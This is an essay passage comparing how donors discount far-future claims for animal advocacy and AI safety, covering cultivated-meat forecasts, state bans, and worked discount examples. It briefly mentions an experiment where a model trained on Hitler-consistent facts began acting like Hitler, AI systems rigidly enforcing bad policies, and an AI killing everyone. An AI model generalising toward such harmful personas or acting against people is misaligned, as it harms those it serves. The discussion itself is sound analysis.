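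It is unclear whether this industry's predictions have been less accurate than those of other industries, because nobody has scored the promises of rocket companies or biofuel producers in the same way. New industries may generally miss their deadlines. Hardly any of the predictions about animal farming came with a probability, which is also true of most older forecasts.

### A panel that expected very little

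Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*, published in 2022, used forecasters who had no products to sell. The organisation paid five highly ranked Metaculus members and one cultivated-meat scientist to spend 15 hours on the subject without seeing one another's answers. They estimated how much meat made of more than half cultivated cells would be sold worldwide in a single year.

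| Tonnes sold in a year | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| Over 1 million | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| Over 10 million | not asked | 3% | 18% |
| Over 50 million | not asked | not asked | 9% |

People produce about 545 million tonnes of meat and seafood a year. The panel thought cultivated meat would probably not reach even 0.02% of that by the middle of the century. But every forecast assumed that nobody would build transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the whole economy and society. A donor who expects such AI soon can't use these figures directly.

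The forecasters disagreed mostly about whether a factory can grow meat more efficiently than an animal. Optimists pointed out that a factory needs to grow only the part people eat, not the brain or bones. Pessimists replied that an animal is already a well-designed system for growing meat, with its own immune system to keep out infection. Cars and planes beat horses and birds by working in a completely different way, whereas cultivated meat tries to copy the biology. Several forecasters also relied on David Humbird's engineering study, which found that cheap production would be very difficult.

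The Unjournal later commissioned two evaluations of this work. The evaluators rated it 85 and 70 out of 100, but both thought it too pessimistic. Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, objected that the combined figures hid a large disagreement. Two of the six forecasters had given more than a 40% chance of passing 50 million tonnes, yet the published figure was 9%.

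The difference comes from how the organisation combined the answers. It turned each probability into odds and took the geometric mean, which gives low answers more influence than a plain average does. If two forecasters say 40% and the other four say 3.7%, the geometric method gives 9% and the plain average gives 16%. Both methods are defensible, but a donor deciding whether to fund the technology would want to know that two of the six forecasters put its chance at 40%.

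Manheim also thought the panel had overlooked luxury foods. Cultivated foie gras could be profitable at prices far too high for mince, and the profits could pay for developing cheaper products, much as Tesla started with a sports car. This is a good reason to expect some companies to survive, but a weaker reason to expect the end of animal farming, since luxury products replace very few animals.

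The other evaluator, the biologist Estere Seinkmane, considered the forecasts out of date. By 2025 regulators had approved about eight products, some companies claimed costs below $20 a kilogram, and the field had more than 250 researchers. The panel had given only a 52% chance of that many researchers by 2036. The field was growing, but the main forecasts were about tonnes sold, and sales were still tiny. Manheim agreed that the industry would probably miss 100,000 tonnes by 2031 and disputed mainly the figures for 2051, which nobody can check yet.

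Forecasts can also affect what they predict. According to Manheim, the study reduced charitable funding for cultivated meat, so its pessimism may have partly helped cause the outcome it predicted. The companies' optimism helped them raise more than $3 billion from investors, but their predictions still did not come true.

The study's two authors had each listed what would change their minds. One wanted credible evidence of costs below $100 a kilogram, and companies have since claimed much lower costs. The other wanted someone to produce more than 1,000 tonnes within two years, which nobody did. One of the low cost figures came from research linked to Believer Meats, which had raised $390 million and built a plant designed to produce 12,000 tonnes a year. The company filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, according to Live in the Future, three months after the evaluations appeared.

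### Cultivated meat in 2026

The Good Food Institute is a charity that promotes alternatives to animal products. Its *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) says that companies are allowed to sell cultivated meat in Singapore, the United States and Australia. Investors put $73.9 million into cultivated meat in 2025, down from $139 million in 2024, and the number of companies specialising in it fell from 155 to 142.

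The largest plant, in Sydney, belongs to the company Vow and has tanks that hold 35,000 litres in total. Vow claims it can make over a tonne a week. At that rate, producing 100,000 tonnes a year would take nearly 2,000 such plants.

American shops have sold cultivated meat only briefly. *Lab-Grown Meat Is Hitting Grocery Shelves* (Opeyemi) reports that a grocer in Berkeley, California, offered meatballs by Mission Barns for one day in November 2025, at $13.99 for eight. They were mostly plant protein with some cultivated pork fat, so they might not have counted towards the panel's totals. GFI also mentions cultivated salmon in a few restaurants, but CSG Midwest's *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across the Midwest* (2026) says that nobody in the country was producing lab-grown meat for sale in April 2026. Perhaps the second source did not count fish, but sales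 are negligible on either account.

Cultivated meat has advanced further technically than commercially. Rethink Priorities had said that the liquid that feeds the cells would need to cost less than $1 a litre, and several companies now report $0.20 or less. It had also said that production would need tanks of tens of thousands of litres, and Vow now has a 20,000-litre tank. But cheap ingredients alone don't make the whole process cheap. AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive* describes companies turning to many small tanks instead of a few huge ones, which is technically easier but probably costs more to build for each pound of meat.

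Politicians have become another obstacle. When Rethink Priorities chose signs of public resistance to forecast, it asked about mass protests and opinion surveys, but the resistance came as laws. Florida and Alabama banned cultivated meat in 2024, and by May 2026 eight American states had restricted its sale or manufacture, according to RFD News' *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States* (2026). A federal appeals court has upheld Florida's ban, and Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026) predicts that other states will follow. Italy banned sales in late 2023, according to Fortune (2024).

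Some of these laws are set to expire, Indiana's and Texas's in 2027 and South Dakota's in 2031. South Dakota's governor vetoed a bill with much the same effect but no end date. But if the permanent bans last as long as the referendum results in the previous section, they could still be in force long after the technical problems are solved.

### Half the cattle by 2030

In 2019, RethinkX, a think tank that studies how new technology disrupts industries, predicted that the number of cows in the United States would fall by half by 2030, leaving cattle farmers nearly bankrupt. It expected the main cause to be precision fermentation, in which microbes make proteins such as those in milk.

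The country had about 95 million cattle at the start of 2019 and about 86 million at the start of 2026, a fall of 9%, or about 1.4% a year. To halve the 2019 number by the end of 2030, the herd would have to shrink by about 11% a year for five years.

Even the small decline is poor evidence for the forecast. Drought and high costs led ranchers to sell breeding cows, and beef prices then reached record highs. If shoppers had been switching to new proteins, prices should have fallen. According to CSG Midwest, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization expects the world to eat 13% more meat in 2032 than at the start of the decade.

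### Would advanced AI end farming?

Some animal advocates now think that AI could succeed where the companies failed. Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, suggested that AI might make cultivated meat cheaper than ordinary meat within a few years, though he also thought it could make factory farming more intensive. For over a decade, companies had been promising that cheap cultivated meat was only a few years away. AI is a new reason to believe this, and a better one than most, but people also had reasons for the earlier predictions.

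Some people who work on AI are almost certain that transformative AI would end factory farming, and one puts the chance at about 99%. They argue that an AI that could design machines able to copy themselves could easily grow meat. They also argue that ordinary humans may no longer run the world. A company that wanted to mine Venus, for example, would send robots, which don't eat meat. One advocate of this view sees only two plausible futures, one where AI progress stalls and one where nearly everything changes, including the laws that now protect farmers.

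An animal advocate on the other side gives an 80% chance that transformative AI makes cultivated meat possible. If it does, he gives a 40% chance that cultivated meat, or some other method without living animals, comes to supply most of the world's meat. Multiplying the two gives

0.80 × 0.40 = 32%

as the chance that AI makes factory farms obsolete. He was answering a blogger who had used 70% for the second step, which gives 56%.

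He chose the lower number because AI would make farming cheaper too. Robots could look after the animals, and better genetics could make them grow faster. Cultivated meat saves the energy that an animal spends on growing bones and moving around, but the saving is small for some species. Farmed shrimp, for instance, need less than two kilograms of feed per kilogram of shrimp. If a rich society could feed someone farmed meat for $10 a year or cultivated meat for $10.25, the difference in price would hardly matter, and people would eat whichever they preferred. He expects many to prefer farmed meat.

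An experiment in Singapore, which GFI describes, tested that preference fairly directly. Everyone ate ordinary chicken nuggets, but the researchers told some people that theirs were cultivated. Those people accepted the nuggets less readily. When the researchers also explained the benefits of cultivated meat, acceptance rose to about the level for ordinary chicken. So the label put people off, but a short explanation overcame this, at least for one meal.

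Surveys give the sceptic more support. Only 19% of Americans said they would buy cultivated meat based on what they knew, although 59% said they were at least somewhat likely to try a free sample. But hardly anyone has tasted the product, and these answers can't show what people will want after AI has transformed their society.

The table shows how much evidence there is for the main steps on each side.

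| Step | Who relies on it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up work on cultivated meat | Those who expect farming to end | Several companies have AI projects, according to GFI |
| Cultivated meat becomes cheap | Those who expect farming to end | Much cheaper ingredients, but no mass production |
| Farmed meat becomes equally cheap | Those who expect it to survive | Feed needs are known, but the effect of AI is a guess |
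| People prefer farmed meat at similar prices | Those who expect it to survive | Surveys and the Singapore experiment, with mixed results |
| Today's bans lose their force | Those who expect farming to end | None |
| Ordinary humans stop running the world | Those who expect farming to end | None |

The 32% figure also depends on an assumption that many of his opponents reject, that humans as we know them continue to exist. Suppose someone gives that a 50% chance if transformative AI arrives, and is sure that farming would otherwise end. The total chance that farming ends is then

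0.5 × 32% + 0.5 × 100% = 66%

If the chance that ordinary humans continue is only 10%, the total chance that farming ends is 93%. Two people can therefore agree on every claim about meat and still give very different odds that farming will survive. Farming would also end in some terrible futures, such as one in which an AI kills everyone.

A further problem with the second step is that cultivated meat could supply most of the world's meat without making farms obsolete. If people became rich enough to eat twice as much meat, and 51% of it was cultivated, farmers would still produce about 534 million tonnes a year, nearly as much as today.

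### Advice to animal advocates

Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, who mostly think about AI, expect little about the world to be the same by 2035. Anima International, which campaigns for farmed animals, asked them to review what this would mean for animal charities, and they spent about three days on it. They also expect new technology to replace farmed animals, as tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons.

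These comparisons are not very close, because farmers wanted oxen only for the work they did, while people who like traditional meat want the animal product itself. Horses may be a better comparison. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and still has more than 6 million horses, mostly because people enjoy them. Vaintrob and West accept that nostalgia could keep some farms going, but think wild animals are a more likely source of suffering after such a change.

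They were sceptical of most speculative projects that combine animals and AI. They count a project's effects after AI transforms the world as roughly zero, unless there is a specific reason to expect those effects to last and to be good. They reject the argument that a tiny chance of helping vast numbers of future animals is enough to justify a project, because the project could just as easily do harm.

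Training AI systems to care about animals might have no lasting effect, because developers may train later systems in a completely different way. It might also backfire. If farming was going to end anyway, an AI trained to follow fixed standards for treating hens properly might keep hen farms running.

Vaintrob and West were more hopeful about preventing bad rules from becoming permanent. For example, the American government buys surplus farm products. If AI systems enforced such a policy indefinitely, farmers could go on raising animals that nobody wanted to eat. But Vaintrob and West knew of no project of this kind ready for large donations.

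Their rule also affects ordinary campaigns. One estimate of the impact of Anima International's work in Poland assumed that companies' promises about animal welfare would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West sketched an alternative that allows for AI, with a median of 9 years. They suggested heavily discounting any campaign that takes ten years or more to help animals. Harris accepts that focusing on quick results is reasonable, but he likes it least of the options he considers because it makes factory farming less likely to end before transformative AI arrives.

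One reader thought the discount was too steep. He listed six ways the world might look in 2050, and in three of them McDonald's still exists and has no obvious reason to abandon its cage-free egg promise. In the exchange, Vaintrob and West claimed only that nobody should assume such a promise will keep its full value, which is a weaker claim than their rule. The size of the discount depends almost entirely on how soon someone expects AI to transform the world. A donor who thinks that is unlikely before 2060 could still count most of the 37 years.

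## Should both causes get the same discount?

A donor who distrusts forecasts about the year 2500 has the same reason to distrust them whether they concern animals or computers. This suggests that far-future claims of the same kind, with evidence of the same quality, should get the same discount whatever cause they support. One cause may still get a smaller discount because its evidence is better, or have a higher estimated value after the discount because its advocates claimed more to begin with.

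Advocates of either cause can fail this test. An animal advocate might reject AI safety as guesswork, then bring up the billions of digital minds that a cage-free campaign could one day help. An AI researcher might doubt that concern for hens will outlast the century, then assume that a civilisation that survives the century will be safe for millions of years.

Animal charities and AI charities can both serve beneficiaries who don't exist yet, so that fact doesn't justify different discounts. A chicken raised for meat lives about six weeks, so a campaign that needs three years to change a supermarket's policy helps only birds that haven't hatched. Most people who care about chickens accept that those birds count. For both causes, the donor has to judge how well anyone can foresee the effect.

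### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose $10,000 given to an animal campaign has a measured benefit of 10 and a claimed far-future benefit of 200, in some unit that lets us compare helping animals with helping people. The same money given to an AI safety project has a measured benefit of 1 and a claimed far-future benefit of 1,000. Let d be the share of a far-future claim that the donor keeps after discounting it. The totals are

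animal campaign = 10 + 200d

AI safety project = 1 + 1,000d

They are equal when 800d = 9, which makes d about 0.011.

| Share kept (d) | Animal campaign | AI safety project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 210 | 1,001 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 101 |
| 0.01125 | 12.25 | 12.25 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 10.2 | 2 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 |

A donor who discounts every far-future estimate by 90% still rates AI safety more than three times as good as animal advocacy. Animal advocacy ranks higher only if she divides those estimates by about 89 or more.

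An uneven discount has a much larger effect. If she keeps a thousandth of the AI claim and all of the animal claim, the animal campaign leads by 210 to 2, or 105 to 1. With the same discount for both, it never leads by more than 10 to 1.

The ranking of the two causes flips where d equals the difference in measured benefits divided by the difference in far-future claims, so changing one input can move that point a long way or remove it.

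| Change to the example | Order flips at |
|---|---|
| None | 0.011 |
| Animal campaign's measured benefit is 100 | 0.12 |
| AI project's far-future claim is 1 million | 0.000009 |
| AI project's measured benefit is 12 | never, AI safety always leads |
| AI project's far-future claim is 150 | never, the animal campaign always leads |

People who think they are arguing about the discount may therefore disagree mostly about the inputs. Nobody can measure whether the far-future claim for AI safety should be set at 150 or 1 million, and that choice matters more here than any reasonable dispute over d.

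The test also allows different discounts where the evidence differs. If the donor has good reason to keep 2% of the AI claim and 0.5% of the animal claim, AI safety wins by 21 to 11. If the percentages are reversed, animal advocacy wins by 14 to 6. A fourfold difference in the quality of evidence is enough to decide which cause wins, so it matters whether either cause has such an advantage.

### Where the evidence differs

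Animal charities can count some of their results. Researchers know roughly how many hens live outside cages, but nobody can count the AI disasters that a grant prevented. The example already includes this advantage in the measured benefit of 10. A donor who also uses it to justify a smaller discount on the speculative benefit of 200 counts it twice, unless results for hens today are evidence about effects on minds in 2500.

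She can check by putting the same questions to both far-future claims.

| Question | Animal campaign | AI safety project |
|---|---|---|
| Does it change anything now? | Yes for laws and company practices, barely for diets | Models misbehave less, for reasons that researchers can't fully separate |
| Would the change last? | Many laws last a century, changes in diet fade | Yes, unless a later disaster ends humanity anyway |
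| Could it do harm? | People may eat chickens instead of cows | It may speed up dangerous systems |
| Would it affect the far future? | Only if concern for hens extends to later minds | Yes, if it prevents extinction |

Animal advocates have better evidence on the first question, and AI safety has a more direct answer to the last. On the other two, both causes have a little data but rely mostly on argument. A donor could reasonably keep a few times more of one claim than of the other after discounting, but a hundredfold difference seems hard to defend.

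Animal advocacy used to have a clearer advantage in feedback than it does now. In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (2018), Sentience Institute co-founder Jacy Reese Anthis found it unclear which cause had better short-term measures of progress, but leaned slightly towards moral circle expansion, the effort to get people to care about more kinds of beings. AI safety researchers could prove theorems then, but the theorems might have been irrelevant to the systems companies later built. Today researchers can replay a real model's attack, change one detail and see whether the model stops. This gives them feedback faster than animal advocates get when they wait years for a supermarket to change the eggs it sells.

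Faster feedback helps researchers find out what works on present models, which is a reason to trust the AI project's measured benefit more, and perhaps to raise it. But it does little to support the claim of 1,000, because neither an experiment on a 2026 model nor a count of hens can show what will happen in 2500.

### Which past cases to compare with

Nate Soares, the MIRI researcher who answered Hurford by contrasting mathematics with social engineering, would give the two causes different discounts. He thinks they belong to different reference classes, the sets of past cases that forecasters compare a new case with. He said he would welcome an attempt to test this with numbers.

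Anthis called the difficulty of social change the strongest argument for AI alignment over his own cause. He also gave some evidence against that argument. Silicon Valley often spends large sums on research that produces little, while small groups of organisers with little money helped bring about revolutions in Serbia and Egypt. (In Egypt, the army took power back within three years.) He didn't think a few examples on either side proved much.

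The distinction also doesn't separate the two causes, because both include technical and social work. In animal advocacy, the technical project of growing meat from cells has missed most of its deadlines, while the social campaign to get companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens has gone fairly well. AI safety includes lobbying governments and, with the OpenAI grant, trying to influence a company. If Soares is right about the two records, a donor should trust AI theory more than AI lobbying, and discount the lobbying about as much as a campaign for hens.

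A donor who chooses a reference class after choosing the cause can easily fail the consistency test. An animal campaign can be compared to the American referendums, whose effects often last a century, or to appeals to eat less meat, which hardly work. AI safety can be compared to the founding of information theory or to the many failed attempts to steer an industry. Suppose that each cause has one plausible class with a 30% success rate and another with a 0.3% success rate. A donor who uses the higher rate for one cause and the lower rate for the other gives the first a hundredfold advantage without evidence about either. If she instead gives both classes equal weight for both causes, she estimates about a 15% chance of success for each.

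Soares also denied that AI safety was speculative at all. He imagined someone in 1942 proposing work on how to contain nuclear reactions, when physicists already knew that a chain reaction was possible and governments were paying for a bomb. He thought it would be silly to call that work speculative, and just as silly to call AI safety speculative when companies were spending billions of dollars a year to make AI more capable.

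This is a good answer to doubts that powerful AI will exist, but a weaker one to doubts that a particular grant will make it safer. The physicists who started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942 had neutron-absorbing rods and knew why they would stop the reaction. AI researchers don't understand their systems nearly as well.

His answer to the low odds of any one team solving the problem was to fund more teams. Ten independent teams with a 5% chance each have a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all rely on the same mistaken picture of AI, the chance stays close to 5%. Similarly, ten animal charities with different methods are more likely to produce at least one success than ten that all hand out leaflets.

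### When the animal case depends on AI

If AI systems permanently fix humanity's values, a campaign for hens will matter in 2500 mainly through its effect on those systems' values. The far-future argument for animal advocacy then shares much of the uncertainty of the argument for AI safety. It would be inconsistent for a donor to dismiss AI safety because very capable AI may never arrive, but assume it will arrive when estimating how long a campaign's effects last.

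Suppose both far-future claims in the example depend on very capable AI arriving this century, and she gives that a 50% chance. The claims shrink to 100 and 500, and the order flips at a d of 0.0225 instead of 0.011. If she had halved only the AI safety claim, the order would have flipped at 0.03.

The animal claim also depends on two steps of its own. People have to keep control of the AI, since kinder human values make no difference to a system that ignores them. The people who decide what the AI values must also share the public's new attitudes. If the donor gives the first step an 80% chance and the second 25%, and the original claim made no allowance for either, the 100 becomes 20. But the AI safety project has to solve the hard problem of making AI easier to control, which the animal campaign can leave to others.

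*Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?*, a 2026 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, considers how much of the case for working on animal welfare remains if AI soon transforms the world. The author expects factory farming to end and worries more about wild animals suffering on other planets.

The essay gives two arguments for still working on animals. The first is that concern for animals might be easy to add, because AI companies could write it into the principles they train their models on, or use tests and training data that reward it. The second is that training an AI to be indifferent to animals might damage its other values. The evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on 90 harmless statements that fitted Adolf Hitler's life, such as having a German Shepherd. The model began to act like Hitler in ways the statements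 didn't cover. If models generalise that widely, a company that trains its model not to complain about eating meat might get a less caring system than it wanted. Nobody has shown that this happens with animals, but researchers could test it fairly soon.

Even so, the essay calls the arguments for animal-focused work "pretty tenuous", partly because its author thinks a future of flourishing humans with almost no animals, and no animal suffering, would be at least 90% as good as one where animals flourish too. Someone who disagrees should change that estimate, because a discount for uncertainty can't settle what animals' lives are worth. A commenter made a point closer to the consistency test, saying that AI safety researchers often assume an aligned AI will care about animals because some humans do. The commenter thought this was probably true, but that people shouldn't be satisfied with a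 shallow argument when so much depends on it.

### Anthis and Lewis

Anthis argued for moral circle expansion over AI alignment partly because he doubted that the far future would be good. He answered the argument that preventing extinction keeps humanity's options open by saying that these include bad options, such as a civilisation that uses vast numbers of digital minds for labour or entertainment and ignores their suffering. He put the chance that humanity will fail to extend its concern to all sentient beings at roughly 5% to 30%, and admitted that he based this on little more than intuition.

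To see why this matters, suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation is worth 100 if it is good and −90 if it is bad. The table compares a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival with the same increase in the chance that a surviving civilisation is good.

| Chance that a surviving civilisation is good | One more point of survival | One more point of goodness |
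|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 1.71 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 1.71 |
| 95% | 0.91 | 1.71 |

For a pessimist in the top row, better values are worth 34 times as much as survival. For an optimist in the bottom row, they are worth less than twice as much, so AI safety would be the better choice if a grant could buy a point of survival for half the price of a point of goodness, but nobody knows either price.

Gregory Lewis, whose view of uncertain best guesses came up earlier, paid Sentience Institute $1,000 on condition that Anthis publish the essay, although he didn't necessarily agree with it, and then wrote a reply. He argued that a wide moral circle is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to go well. Designers who care little about animals might still build a system that learns values without copying their mistakes. Designers who care about every sentient being might be selfish or careless in other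 ways, or find themselves in an arms race. He thought moral circle expansion could matter as much as alignment only if making a good AI required morally faultless people.

His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that ordinary animal campaigns are an odd choice if the aim is to influence the people who build AI. He suggested, not very seriously, that a petting zoo at the AI laboratory DeepMind might achieve more than abolishing factory farming. Anthis answered that such direct approaches would seem aggressive and cause a backlash. He also thought farmed animals were a good stand-in for the minds he worried about, because there are so many of them and most people ignore them. Sentience Institute had considered focusing on digital minds but expected that a new charity would struggle to get attention for them.

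Those are sensible reasons for a young organisation to start with hens, but they don't show that a cage-free campaign is a good way to influence AI. Lewis's objection still applies to a donor who gives to such a campaign mainly to help digital minds. Anthis and Paez (2021) later called the approach a "promising strategy" for affecting the far future in *Moral circle expansion*, which is easier to defend than the claim that it should come before alignment.

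Anthis also listed biases that could push people towards each cause. People who eat meat, love science fiction or would like to save the world by being clever might favour alignment. Vegans, people who grew up with pets and admirers of protest movements might favour animals. He decided that the first list described him better, looked at the arguments again and changed his mind. Someone who fits the second list better could do the same, so the exercise is more useful for spotting one's own bias than for ranking the causes.

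### Suspicious convergence

Lewis had already described a pattern that makes him distrust some far-future arguments. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), he imagines a man who says that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says she cares more about human welfare, he tells her that giving to the opera is the best way to promote that too.

The man could be right, but it's unlikely. Suppose a donor scores 100 projects for two kinds of benefit, and both scores follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The same project gets the highest score for both benefits only about one time in ten. With just two projects, this happens two times in three. Projects that are very good in one way are often fairly good in another, but they are rarely the best in both.

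Lewis applied this to people who accept that the far future matters most but still conclude that the animal charity they already supported is best. They usually argue that its side effects will improve the far future and that direct work on the far future is too speculative, but the side effects are speculative too. Few of them compare the two kinds of speculation or ask whether another cause has better side effects. They also tend to recommend the same campaigns for the far future as for animals today, although the campaigns that help the most hens are unlikely to be the ones that most improve the values of AI systems. Lewis said the same of such arguments for global poverty work, and admitted that he had once made them himself.

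He couldn't think of good examples among far-future causes, and blamed this on his own bias or on such causes attracting fewer people. AI safety now offers a possible example. Many of its supporters once based their case on the vast number of future people, and now say that AI safety is also among the best ways to help people alive today. A reasonable explanation is that AI has progressed much faster than most people expected, so the danger to people alive today looks closer. But a supporter should be able to say how low the chance of catastrophe would have to be for malaria nets to help the present generation more, and should accept that nets are better for that generation if the chance turns out to be that low.

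Bias also doesn't make someone wrong, and some people who seem to be rationalising may just be arguing for the cause they were asked to defend. The head of Giving What We Can pointed out that conference organisers kept asking her to argue that poverty was the most important cause, whatever she privately believed, because they wanted each cause to have its best advocate.

### Is proven work a way out?

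A donor could apply a heavy discount to both causes and give to malaria nets, as Hurford planned to. This passes the consistency test if she discounts the long-run effects of nets just as heavily. Setting d to zero for every cause leaves only the measured benefits, and nets have some of the best.

Dickens, like Greaves, objected to the stronger claim that nets are a safe choice. Besides changing the size of the population, nets might lead to more factory-farmed animals and fewer wild ones, and he thought such effects probably mattered more than the lives saved directly. When a critic pressed him for numbers, he gave a donation's direct benefit a value of 1 and its long-run effects an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 500. If the effects follow a bell curve, the donation has a 42% chance of doing harm overall. The critic put the direct benefit at 100 and the long-run effects at an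 average of zero with a standard deviation of 50, which lowers the chance of harm to about 2%. The only important difference between the two estimates is the size of the long-run effects, for which neither person had evidence.

Carl Shulman partly defended the sceptics, arguing that someone who feels a special duty to people living now has a good reason to fund nets, whatever happens later. Dickens replied that this doesn't help a donor who is only 10% confident in such a duty and otherwise counts everyone equally, because the long-run effects still dominate her calculation. Shulman suggested that she could instead divide her money in proportion to her confidence, giving a tenth to nets.

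Sceptics want strong evidence that something works before they believe it does. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argued in *Two observations about ‘skeptical vs speculative’ effective altruism* that nobody has such evidence for the sceptics' own view that funding proven work does more good than funding promising but unproven work. Finding out would take a very large study of, for example, the long-run returns to basic science. He compared the sceptics to the logical positivists, philosophers who held that statements about the world are meaningless unless someone can verify them, although nobody could verify that statement. He thought the problem called for care but did not refute the sceptics.

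One of the two sceptics who replied in the comments didn't rule out funding speculative work, but preferred to fund it less often than most effective altruists do. He would back a charity that definitely had a 1% chance of doing 101 times as much good as nets, because its expected value is slightly higher, but not one whose 1% came from rough guesses. The far-future claims for both animals and AI rest on rough guesses, so he would have to treat them alike.

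The other sceptic defended the rule by its results. People who asked for evidence funded malaria nets and saved thousands of lives, while people who didn't ask backed PlayPumps, roundabouts that were supposed to pump water as children played on them. A commenter replied that nobody needed a trial to reject PlayPumps, which cost four times as much as ordinary pumps and which villagers didn't want, and added that medical researchers can't prove in advance that a line of research will work and that the campaigns against slavery and for the vote had no trials to support them. Because these examples are famous successes, they don't show what the average unproven project achieves, but they do show that a rule against all unproven work would have prevented a great deal of good.

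Unlike Hurford, Brian Tomasik wanted evaluators of animal charities to combine speculation about the far future with measurements of what a charity does now. A donor who does this for animals has to do it for AI safety too. In the example, she would then choose AI safety unless she applied a very heavy discount or changed the inputs.

### If AI changes everything soon

The debate has shifted as more people have come to expect transformative AI within years. In 2025 a team at Rethink Priorities examined the claim that work on other causes is now almost useless because AI will solve their problems, kill everyone, or change the world so much that current plans no longer make sense.

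They thought each version proved less than its supporters believed. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, work on other causes keeps its value in the remaining 90% of cases. New inventions may not be enough to solve a problem, in farming or elsewhere. Good treatments for HIV already exist, but political decisions to cut American aid could still lead to an estimated 14 million deaths by 2030, from HIV and other causes. The team also noted that Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that, barring something unforeseeable, humanity would face extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government by the end of the century. Nuclear weapons led to none of these, and ordinary diplomacy continued to matter.

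They also applied something like the consistency test. If nobody can tell what the world will be like after advanced AI, it is hard to know which of today's safety projects will still be useful. Uncertainty that counts against a ten-year animal campaign therefore also counts against a ten-year AI project.

Readers objected that the team had picked an easy target, because few people think other causes are worthless and many just think AI is more important. One reader suggested a milder claim, that AI removes 50% to 90% of the value of other work, and gave the example of work on factory farming keeping 30% of its value.

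In the worked example, if AI cuts only the animal campaign's far-future claim, from 200 to 60, the point at which the order flips drops only slightly, from 0.011 to 0.0096. If AI also cuts the measured benefit from 10 to 3, because it transforms farming before most of the hens leave their cages, the order flips at 0.0021, and even a very heavy discount leaves AI safety ahead. But if the AI project also loses half of its far-future claim because its methods don't work on later systems, the order flips at 0.0045. Short timelines therefore hurt the animal campaign mainly by threatening its near-term results, and a campaign that gets hens out of cages next year loses much less than one that needs a decade.
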